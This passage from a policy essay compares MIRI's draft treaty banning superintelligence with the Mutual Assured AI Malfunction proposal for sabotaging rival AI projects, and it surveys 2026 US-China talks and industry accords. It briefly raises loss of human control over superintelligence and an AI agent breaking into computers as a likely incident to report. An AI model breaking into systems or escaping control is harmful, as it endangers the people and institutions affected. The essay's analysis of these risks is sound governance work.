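The NPT has also survived failures that the MIRI draft could not. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the treaty, and North Korea left it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their draft requires members to help stop outsiders from building one, or at least not to obstruct efforts to stop them. A violator could face sanctions and eventually stronger measures to disrupt its work.

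### Objections to the proposal

Lewis doubts that anyone can yet set a lasting limit on AI, so he calls talk of agreements premature. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They call their numbers guesses and expect models trained at the limit to become more capable before any agreement takes effect. By the trend they use, a model trained at the limit in November 2026 could match one that needed three times as much computing a year earlier, which would nearly close the gap with DeepSeek-R1. They answer that uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low, and that members could change it. This is reasonable, but governments would have to renegotiate a technical limit often while their companies pressed them to raise it.

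Lewis also warns that each additional participant makes an agreement harder to reach, and that China might join talks mainly to slow the United States. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The MIRI draft deals with the number of participants by giving the two leading powers control of the council. The risk that China would use talks to slow the United States is harder to deal with, because the United States is ahead and would lose more from a halt.

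Others fear that tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that building superintelligence could be worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison depends on whether superintelligence can be built soon and whether those people could control it, so a reader who doubts either will give more weight to the risks of surveillance.

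Perhaps the most serious technical objection is that the draft leaves the chips in place. A government that broke the agreement might finish a prohibited system before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the factories could lengthen the time it needed to a decade or more, but would also end much of the permitted use. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version, knowing that new methods that need less training could make it inadequate.

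### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect voluntary pauses to change how governments behave. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, for instance by secretly corrupting a training run. Rivals would have reason to act even if they expected the project to fail, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger them too.

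*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are already deterred from racing for AI dominance, because rivals could easily sabotage their data centres. To keep this deterrence from causing a war, it recommends that governments agree on the steps by which a dispute could escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to prevent false alarms.

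If governments held back from building superintelligence only while they expected their rivals to strike, that would be coercion rather than renunciation. Each would still want superintelligence and could keep competing below the point that provokes an attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The nuclear record suggests that states sometimes respond to force by hiding their work, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor.

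The threat of sabotage could still make renunciation easier. In the example above, a state continues partly because it loses 150 units if only its rival finishes. If it could reliably stop the rival's project, that loss would shrink, and it could stop its own work without having to trust the other side. The MIRI draft relies on a similar threat as a last resort, but its members would first agree on a rule, a way of checking compliance and a process for settling disputes.

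Both approaches need governments to find secret projects in time. Sabotage also needs them to judge correctly when a project has become a bid for dominance. In the Cold War, the trigger for retaliation was a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for peaceful activity. A large training run might be for a commercial model, and a rival that sabotaged it by mistake could start a war while trying to prevent one.

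### How far has diplomacy got?

In autumn 2026 governments and companies agreed on several measures to make AI safer, but none of these required anyone to give up superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The companies could take this step without an industry-wide agreement because a company that lets in evaluators loses little if its competitors refuse to do so, while one that slows down alone could lose customers.

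On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies voluntarily promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could improve how companies manage risks, but it doesn't limit what they may build.

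The United States and China held their first AI dialogue that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Beijing's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it simply an AI dialogue. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

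Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits.

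Expectations rose a little in November. On the 10th the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day Trump announced that they would set "joint guardrails", explaining that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would begin.

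Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A Czech report, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, says China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. It adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 on a narrower version covering decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

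Even a well-monitored version of the agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes. The nuclear taboo likewise covered use but not possession. Bessent separated the agreement from the AI race, of which he said, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". During the week of the summit, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

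The clearest recent call for renunciation came from Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was sharing an essay published on 22 November by Alexandr Wang, who helped write the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang doubted that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He asked researchers to change course but did not, in the passages VOA quotes, ask them to stop. Ansari is one of 435 House members, and an American ban alone would not settle what China would do.

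### Could governments postpone the decision?

Leaders would find postponement easier than a permanent ban, as Erlander did in Sweden. The MIRI agreement is also a postponement, though it could last decades. Members could lift the limits once researchers had a several-year record of solving the problem of control and governments had dealt with risks such as misuse and mass unemployment. A president could present the halt as waiting for a safer technology, and investors would keep some hope of future income.

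A leading state could pause briefly on its own. If its nearest rival is six months behind, it can stop for a few months without being overtaken, though it would then have less of a lead in a later emergency. The United States could use such a pause to test its most capable systems or to show China that it was serious about an agreement.

Sweden was not racing anyone, so it could let its scientists go on preparing while its politicians waited. In AI, the same delay would be much more dangerous. If a five-year pause stopped large training runs but not research, and methods kept improving threefold a year as they have in the past, developers could resume with methods 243 times more efficient. A government that wanted to postpone superintelligence would have to slow research too, or use the pause to build a way of enforcing a longer one.

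Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be an early stage if the two governments make it work. Either government could also take some steps on its own, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, recording where advanced chips are, and funding research on tamper-resistant monitoring. These steps pass the test for acting alone because a state that took them would lose little if its rival did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips even while the race continues, so a government could start before deciding whether to stop.
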